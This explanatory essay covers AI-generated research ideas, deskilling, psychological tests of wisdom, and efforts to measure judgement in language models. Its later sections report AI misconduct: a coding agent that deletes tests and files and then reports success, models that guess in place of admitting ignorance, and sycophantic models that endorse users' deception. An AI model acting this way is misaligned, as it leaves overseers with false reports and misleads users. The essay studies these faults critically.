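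*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested newer systems, with four of its six models dating from 2026. Reviewers who did not know the source gave proposals from AI agents lower marks than human papers from the same year on most measures. This suggests that the gap had not closed, but the AI agents were at a disadvantage because their ideas were still untested, while those in the papers had already been developed. Reviewers also labelled the agents' proposals as AI-generated more often than the human papers, by more than 45 percentage points, so prejudice against AI could have lowered some marks.

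The AI discoveries in mathematics show that models can produce excellent ideas. They also came from a field where a system can easily discard bad ideas without anyone having to see them.

### Looking where other scientists don't

AI systems that learn from published research will tend to suggest ideas that researchers would soon have had themselves. Sourati and Evans (2022), in *Complementary artificial intelligence designed to augment human discovery*, built a system to suggest ideas they would not soon have had. This system is one possible remedy for the crowding described in the study of 41 million papers, which James Evans also worked on.

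They started from the work of Don Swanson, an information scientist. Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked thick blood to Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers, while another reported that fish oil thins blood. Fish oil might therefore relieve the disorder, but hardly anyone read both groups of papers. Experiments later supported the idea.

Sourati and Evans's system looks for similar gaps between materials and useful properties, such as a compound and its ability to treat asthma. It first uses the language of past papers to estimate how plausible each pairing is. It then builds a network in which every paper connects its authors with the materials and properties it mentions. If the same scientists study both a compound and asthma, the two are close together in the network. If only a long chain of papers and authors connects them, scientists are unlikely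 to think of pairing them.

The system puts both measures on a common scale and combines them. A simple version of the score is

score = (1 − |β|) × plausibility + β × distance

where β is a setting between −1 and 1. At zero, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour ideas that scientists are likely to have anyway, and positive values favour ideas they are likely to miss. The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the ranking changes.

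| Candidate | Plausibility | Distance | Score at β = 0 | Score at β = 0.3 | Score at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar compound | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Overlooked compound | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Table salt | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 1.00 |

A moderate setting ranks the overlooked compound first, but the highest setting ranks table salt above it, because that setting scores remote ideas higher even if they make no sense.

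To test the system, the researchers gave it only papers published before a certain date and checked which of its suggestions appeared in later papers. Fewer suggestions appeared as β rose, and for the energy-related properties and 70% of the diseases other than COVID-19, those that did appear usually took longer. For COVID-19, none of the suggestions made with a positive β appeared during the period studied.

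Scientists might have ignored these suggestions because they were bad, so Sourati and Evans scored them using physical calculations or data on how proteins interact, which were available for about 45% of the properties. Average scores did not fall much until β reached about 0.4, and values between 0.2 and 0.3 gave the best balance of promise and unfamiliarity. In some cases, including materials that turn heat into electricity, the suggestions scored higher than scientists' published discoveries.

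These scores are predictions, and a compound that looks good in a calculation may be toxic or impossible to make. The system also doesn't understand why a pairing might work. But it can point a chemist to a connection that would otherwise take years to find, and if the chemist confirms it, together they will have achieved a new integration. A model trained on the same papers can narrow or widen a field's search, depending on whether its designers reward suggestions that resemble what other researchers are pursuing or suggestions that differ from it.

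### What happens to the user's own thinking

A writer or scientist might produce better work with AI but become less able to do it alone. Preiss and Sternberg argue in *Human Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (2025) that people lose mental skills when they stop using them. Sternberg also worries that people will come to accept mediocre work because it saves effort.

Writing is their main example. A writer often finds out what they think by struggling with a draft, since a paragraph that won't fit may expose a gap in the argument. Someone who asks an AI for the draft avoids the struggle and may never find the gap.

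The best evidence they cite is a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students learning mathematics. Some practised with an ordinary AI chatbot and others with a version designed for teaching.

| | Results while using AI | Results after losing access |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Teaching version | 127% better | Little or no loss |

Both columns compare the students with others who never had AI. Students with the ordinary chatbot got more answers right but learned less. The teaching version largely prevented this harm, so the trial is more evidence against careless use of AI than against AI itself. But students who used the teaching version did not do much better on their own, even though they did far better while using it.

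Experienced professionals may lose skills too. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors in Poland whose clinics had introduced AI to help find growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterward. The researchers compared two periods instead of assigning doctors at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the decline.

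Professional Go players had the opposite experience. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*. After AI programs overtook the best human players in 2016, professionals made better moves and more moves that nobody had played before. The researchers judged quality with an AI program, which favours players who imitate such programs, but imitation alone would not obviously lead to more novelty.

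Go players have to compete without AI, so they have a strong reason to learn from it. The doctors and the students with the ordinary chatbot could get their results without learning anything. This difference probably matters more than how powerful the AI is, though no one has tested it directly by giving the same people the same AI under both conditions.

Preiss and Sternberg accept that some skills become obsolete. Few people now need to do long calculations by hand, and intelligence tests no longer give this skill much weight. Losing the ability to build an argument would be more serious, because people also need it to judge the arguments an AI gives them. People can manage without arithmetic because calculators are almost always right, but AI output needs checking, and even the specialist reviewers in Si and colleagues' experiment overrated the AI's ideas.

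## Tests of wise reasoning in people and in language models

Someone who asks an AI how to handle a quarrel with a sister has to judge the advice for themselves, because they can't check it in a proof assistant like Lean or run an experiment on it. The advice will help only if it reflects good judgement about people and about what matters. Psychologists study this quality as wisdom. They have tried to measure it in people since about 1990, and some now want to measure it in machines.

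### Three theories of wisdom

Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, trace the first formal definition and test of wisdom to a group led by Paul Baltes in Berlin. The group defined wisdom as expertise in the important and difficult matters of life. In their test, a person thinks aloud about a problem, such as that of a 15-year-old girl who wants to get married right away. Trained raters score the answer on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to deal with it, attention to context, tolerance of different values, and handling of uncertainty.

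Someone who replies only that 15 is too young will score badly, even though most people would agree. They might score better by asking why the girl is in a hurry, what the law and her family's customs are, and how she might see the marriage at 30. The criterion about values is open to dispute, because a person who believes that nobody should marry at 15 in any culture may be right and still lose marks for intolerance.

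Other psychologists define wisdom as a kind of personality or as a way of reasoning.

| Theory | What wisdom is | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin model | Expertise in the difficult matters of life | Raters score a spoken answer to a stranger's problem |
| Three-dimensional model | A personality that combines a desire to understand life, reflection and compassion | People say how far they agree with statements |
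| Wise reasoning | Strategies for thinking about a particular conflict | Raters score a written or spoken account of the conflict |

The questionnaires are cheap, but wise people may rate themselves lower than foolish people do, because they should be more aware of their faults. Scores on the questionnaire for the three-dimensional model also correlate at 0.27 with the tendency to give answers that make a good impression.

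Scores on the different tests correlate only weakly, usually between 0.20 and 0.40. In 2019 a group of researchers settled on a common model of wisdom, whereas the fourteen authorities in Spearman's day failed to agree on what intelligence is. The model defines wisdom as morally grounded reasoning about problems that affect other people. This reasoning includes considering several perspectives, balancing interests, adapting to the context and recognising the limits of one's knowledge.

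### Scoring one answer

In *Training for Wisdom*, Grossmann, Dorfman and colleagues (2021) asked people to write about a recent conflict of their own, and two raters scored each account for wise reasoning on five themes. A theme scores 1 if the writer doesn't mention it, 2 for one brief mention and 3 for several brief mentions. It scores 4 if the writer develops one point in depth, and 5 if they develop at least two.

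Suppose Maya lent her brother £2,000. When she mentioned the loan at a family dinner, he left the table, and he hasn't answered her messages since. She writes:

> I don't know how bad his finances are, and I may be misreading his silence. He had told our parents that his business was doing well. When I brought up the loan in front of them, I exposed him as a liar who needs his sister's money, so I can see why he walked out. I could let him pay the loan back in small amounts.

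| Theme | What Maya wrote | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Two brief admissions of what she doesn't know | 3 |
| Recognition of change | Nothing | 1 |
| Other people's perspectives | A developed account of how her brother felt | 4 |
| Search for compromise | One brief suggestion | 2 |
| Search for a resolution | Nothing | 1 |

Her average is 2.2, which is high for this test, since scores in the study clustered near the bottom of the scale. If she added that her brother might feel differently in a month, her score for recognising change would rise to 2 and her average to 2.4. The raters agreed closely, but people's scores on two occasions about six weeks apart correlated at only 0.48, so one account is a rough guide to how wisely someone usually reasons.

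### Wisdom and IQ

Dong and colleagues also combined 56 correlations between wisdom and intelligence from 17 samples of people.

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| All wisdom tests with all intelligence tests | 0.12 |
| Wisdom tests that raters score | 0.15 |
| Wisdom questionnaires | 0.03* |
| Berlin test | 0.22 |
| Grossmann's wise reasoning test | 0.05* |
| All wisdom tests with vocabulary and general knowledge | 0.21 |
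| All wisdom tests with abstract reasoning, memory and speed | 0.07 |

*Not statistically significant.

The overall correlation means that differences in intelligence account for a little over 1% of the differences in measured wisdom, compared with about 6% of the differences in reaction time. The Berlin test probably correlates more with intelligence than the others do because it gives marks for knowledge, and people with large vocabularies tend to know more about other things. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* makes the more general point that wisdom tests focused on thinking correlate more with intelligence than tests focused on values or feelings.

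The correlation for wise reasoning stays low even after Spearman's correction for errors of measurement. If the wisdom test has a reliability of 0.48, as in the study by Grossmann and colleagues, and the intelligence test has one of 0.9, the corrected correlation is

0.046 / √(0.48 × 0.9) ≈ 0.07

which is still very small.

These results are good evidence that a high IQ does not make an ordinary adult wise, but weaker evidence against the view that wisdom requires some intelligence. If everyone in a study can follow the story about the 15-year-old and imagine her future, more intelligence might add little, while a person who couldn't do either would answer badly.

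### Defending one's own side

Good judgement also requires people to treat evidence against their opinions fairly. Myside bias is the tendency to find, test and judge evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinions. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed the research on this bias in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and found that its size had very little relation to intelligence.

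In one experiment, American students read that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in the other vehicle in a crash. About 78% wanted the United States to ban it. Other students read the same statistics about an American car, the Ford Explorer, and only 51% thought Germany should ban it. The difference was as large among students of above-average intelligence as among the rest.

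A student could have an unbiased reason for answering differently, such as a reluctance to tell another country what to do, but that doesn't explain the other studies. When people wrote arguments about a controversial issue, those who were more intelligent gave more arguments overall, but intelligence was much less related to how many they gave against their own position. Most of the participants were university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population. This would weaken any correlation, but in several of the studies the correlation was zero.

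Intelligence did help when the instructions told people to set their beliefs aside. For example, they might have to assume that everything people smoke is healthy, then decide whether it follows that cigarettes are healthy. More intelligent people were better at seeing that it does. They seem better able to set their opinions aside, but no more likely to notice without a warning that they should. If so, more of this ability will improve someone's judgement only when something prompts them to use it.

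### Writing about oneself as "she" or "he"

Grossmann and colleagues tested whether a simple habit could supply the prompt. In their first experiment, 149 people in Canada agreed to keep a diary for four weeks about social events such as arguments and celebrations. Half wrote about themselves in the first person and half in the third person, so that someone called Chris would write "Chris thinks" instead of "I think".

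A second, one-week experiment with 406 people in the United States and Canada added a group that got no instructions about pronouns. Before and after each experiment, people wrote about a recent conflict without being told which pronouns to use. The table gives the average gain in wise reasoning on an adjusted version of the five-point scale.

| Diary | Gain after four weeks | Gain after one week |
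|---|---|---|
| Third person | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| First person | 0.02* | 0.16 |
| No instructions | – | 0.13 |

*Not statistically significant.

In both experiments, people who wrote in the third person improved significantly more than the others. They gained most in humility, considering other people's perspectives and looking for a resolution. But the effects were small. After the four-week experiment, the third-person group's final scores were not significantly higher than the first-person group's. In the shorter experiment, people who kept an ordinary diary improved about half as much as the third-person group, so about half of that group's improvement may have come from practice at writing about conflicts.

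Grossmann and colleagues think the third person helps by drawing attention away from the self. After four weeks, people in the third-person group used words such as "we" and "our" more often relative to "I" and "me". This change accounted for only about 14% of their gain, however.

The benefit carried over to new conflicts, whereas training in mental speed seems to help only with the tasks people have practised. Nobody in the study became faster or improved their memory, and both groups did the same amount of writing. People therefore made a small gain at the fourth level, better judgement of ends and of one's own limits, without a gain in speed or competence. But the gain was in what they wrote about a conflict, and an outsider might not have noticed any difference in how they behaved during the next one.

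### Strategies for problems that no method can solve

Grossmann has since worked with computer scientists and other psychologists to apply these ideas to AI. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, begin with the purpose of wisdom, which they take to be coping with intractable problems. A problem can be intractable for several reasons:

- The values at stake have no common scale, as when a parent must choose between fairness to one child and peace in the family.
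- The choice will change what the person wants, as having a child often does.
- Nobody can list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities.
- Tiny differences at the start lead to very different results.
- The rules of the situation keep changing.
- The situation is far outside anyone's experience.
- A best answer exists, but finding it would take too much computation.

Only the last of these is clearly due to a lack of computing power. A mind that ran a million times faster would choose better chess moves, but it would be no closer to having a common scale for comparing fairness with peace.

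Johnson and colleagues divide the strategies people use for such problems into two levels. The lower level produces possible answers, using rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might develop, and formal methods such as a doctor's risk score. These strategies often conflict. For example, "look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both reasonable advice, but neither helps a person decide when to follow the other.

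The upper level manages the lower one by obtaining the right information, choosing between strategies that disagree, and checking whether the result makes sense. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist called Daphne recognises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether his experience applies to this unusual case, and accepts his opinion. Trusting her own judgement and trusting a colleague are both lower-level strategies, and Daphne's wisdom lies in how she chooses between them.

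This is a form of metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. Checking a proof for mistakes is also metacognition, but the proof is either right or wrong. Johnson and colleagues are interested in cases where several people hold partly incompatible views, each of which may be partly right.

### Why AI might lack the upper level

Johnson and colleagues accept that language models have simple forms of metacognition, such as judging whether a step in an easy mathematics problem is going in the right direction. But they cite evidence that models often invent an answer when they should admit ignorance, and that models misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

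They suggest two causes. The first is that training usually rewards a model's output and ignores how the model reached it. Suppose a developer trains a model on ten family disputes, and the best advice in seven of them is to find a mediator. A model that always recommends a mediator will look wise in those seven cases, even though its advice doesn't depend on anyone's circumstances.

The second possible cause is the design of the models. A language model produces one word or part of a word at a time, and information within it flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard for a model to reflect on its own thoughts. But a model can read what it has already written, which weakens the argument. Current models use this ability to abandon a failed approach and try another, as they often must when searching for a proof. In the project on Fermat's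 Last Theorem, AI agents also postponed tasks that they judged too hard for the time available. These problems are well defined, though, so we can't infer from these successes whether a model can balance the interests of two people in a dispute.

Johnson and colleagues propose to train the upper level by teaching a model first which strategy suits a case and then how to carry it out. Alternatively, the model could state its strategy along with its answer and earn a reward only if both were right. The model that always recommends a mediator would then have to give a suitable reason in each case.

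This might produce better reasons without changing how the model decides. Johnson and colleagues cite research in which models' explanations did not match the reasoning that produced their answers. A developer who rewards good explanations could get a model that picks the mediator by habit and then writes a thoughtful justification. People do this too, and Johnson and colleagues note that an explanation can still be useful if it constrains what the person does next.

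Johnson and colleagues would start by testing models on the dilemmas that psychologists give to people, rewritten in new and detailed versions so that models can't recall the answers. Human raters would score the reasoning, or other models would if their scores matched people's. They say some dilemmas should concern the AI itself, such as whether to carry out a request that may be unethical. They also ask how people would know if an AI became wiser than humans, and leave the question open.

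### Knowing when not to answer

Researchers can already measure one small part of metacognition, which is whether a model admits that it doesn't know a fact. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures this with a test called AA-Omniscience. The test calculates how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it didn't answer correctly. These figures come from the firm's reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

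| Model | Guessed when it didn't know |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first, with Astra's rate, would give 236 wrong answers and admit ignorance 164 times. The second, with Argon's rate, would give 16 wrong answers and admit ignorance 384 times. The second is far safer for a user who can't check the facts.

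Astra also scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, so great skill at unfamiliar puzzles doesn't guarantee that a model will admit ignorance. The test doesn't show whether Astra fails to recognise its ignorance or recognises it and guesses anyway. It can also make an overly cautious model look good, since one that declined every question would have a rate of zero but be useless.

Whether to guess depends partly on what a mistake would cost. If a right answer is worth 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining is worth nothing, a model that has a probability p of being right should answer when

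p > c / (1 + c)

If mistakes lose no points, as in many exams, the model should always guess. If a mistake loses nine times as many points as a right answer earns, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. A model trained on tests that don't deduct points for mistakes will learn to guess, even if it can estimate very well how likely its answer is to be right. Developers could probably correct this habit without making the model more intelligent. But the model would also need to recognise that it should be more cautious about a drug dose than about a film, which requires some judgement about what matters to the user.

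### Reading people and giving them advice

Wise advice also depends on understanding other people. *PerSo* (2026) tests this with real conversations from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. In one part of the test, models have to infer what people in a conversation believe, intend and feel. Another part measures social behaviour.

Larger models generally did better. The best model slightly outperformed the best human participant on the behavioural task, but the best human outperformed every model on all three kinds of inference. Emotions were the hardest to infer for both people and models. Letting models reason for longer sometimes helped them infer emotions, but it had little effect on the other two kinds of inference and occasionally made them slightly worse.

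These skills are useful to an adviser, but a con artist needs them too, so the test can't show whether larger models use their understanding of people well.

In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) had Americans rate answers to dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column in The New York Times. The participants rated answers by OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the columnist's.

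A high rating can be misleading, however, because people tend to like advice that takes their side. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who received flattering advice about a conflict became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated the flattering answers as better.

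Another test from Cheng's group, *ELEPHANT* (2025), doesn't need a panel to decide which advice is best. The researchers described the same moral conflict to a model twice, once from each side. In 48% of cases, the models told both the wrongdoer and the person wronged that they weren't at fault. This inconsistency is a clear failure of judgement, and a rater who saw only one of the answers could easily have missed it. Developers have released much stronger models since these experiments, so the exact figures may be out of date, but the method would work equally well on a new model.

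### Is wisdom just enough intelligence?

Chang (2026), in *Architectural Wisdom*, considers the objection that wisdom needs no separate name. On this view, which Chang calls the intelligence-completeness thesis, a sufficiently intelligent system will think about the distant future, consider everyone its actions affect and avoid irreversible losses, because all of these influence whether it achieves its goals. Chang accepts that more intelligent systems handle such things better on average, but gives several reasons to distinguish wisdom from intelligence.

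The first argument is that intelligence is the ability to achieve a goal, while wisdom is the ability to judge whether the goal is worth pursuing. This follows easily from Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, but critics of that definition already count questioning goals as part of intelligence, so the argument can't settle the dispute by itself.

Chang's second reason is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are independent, so a very intelligent system could have a terrible goal. Even if the thesis is true, it shows only that such a system is possible. Whether more intelligent AI systems will usually have better judgement is a factual question, and the answer depends on how developers train them.

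Chang also describes an AI coding agent that, when told to clean up a software project, deletes the tests that show when the program is broken, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang regards this as intelligence without wisdom. A defender of the thesis could reply that the agent misunderstood what the programmer wanted, and that a more intelligent one would have realised that the tests were there for a reason. This reply is convincing here, but less so for Chang's example of social media, where a system that maximises the time people spend on a site may correctly predict that it will promote outrage and still have no reason to stop.

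Finally, Chang observes that models have become much more capable in three years but still flatter users and invent facts. This is a better kind of evidence, though a fault can persist while becoming rarer. Together with the research on people, it makes the simplest version of the thesis implausible. In Chalmers's terms, intelligence does not strictly track wisdom, since a person with a much higher IQ is often no wiser. It could still track wisdom loosely, so that enough intelligence would eventually guarantee any level of wisdom. People are presumably wiser than dogs partly because they can imagine the distant future and other points of view. Correlations within one species can't show how a much larger difference in intelligence would affect wisdom.

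Even if that is true, nobody knows how much intelligence would be enough, so developers have a reason to work on judgement directly. Chang proposes a separate layer that must consider, before an AI acts, how far ahead to count the consequences, whose interests to count, and which losses nobody could undo. The coding agent would then have to stop before it deleted the tests. Chang hasn't tested the proposal in an experiment. The layer would also need good judgement, because an agent that asked permission before deleting every temporary file would be too annoying to use.

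### From wise answers to good decisions

A test of wisdom that works for people may not work for a language model. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) makes this argument about the bar exam. A student who passes has usually gained an understanding that carries over to legal work. When a model passes, we learn that it can produce answers that look correct, but not whether it could counsel a nervous client or use professional judgement in an unclear situation.

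Wise reasoning may be even easier to imitate than legal reasoning. Maya could raise her score by adding one sentence about how her brother might feel in a month. Language models are trained on a lot of advice, and can add such sentences to any answer whether or not they affect the conclusion. A simple check is to change a fact that should matter. If Maya's brother had borrowed from her five times and never repaid her, telling her to accept small payments would probably no longer be good advice. If a model still gave the same advice, with the same remarks about his point of view, that would show only that it can imitate how wise people write.

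Tests can overrate people too. Dong and colleagues note that tests scored by raters probably capture the best reasoning a person can manage, while questionnaires come closer to what the person usually does. Grossmann and colleagues note that people tend to reason poorly about their own conflicts, which is when they need wisdom most. For example, a counsellor may give clients excellent advice but shout at their own teenager at home.

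Researchers can observe conduct more easily in AI agents than in people. They could give an agent Chang's instruction to clean up a project, without hinting that they were testing its judgement, and record what it deleted and what it asked about first. They would also need projects in which every file was safe to delete, to catch agents that had merely learned to ask every time. The workplace tests by SemiAnalysis, which gave GPT-6.2 Astra credit for asking permission before acting, are a step in this direction.

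Advice about a marriage or a career is much harder to test this way. The person who receives it may need ten years to find out whether the advice was good, and by then the developer will have replaced the model that gave it.
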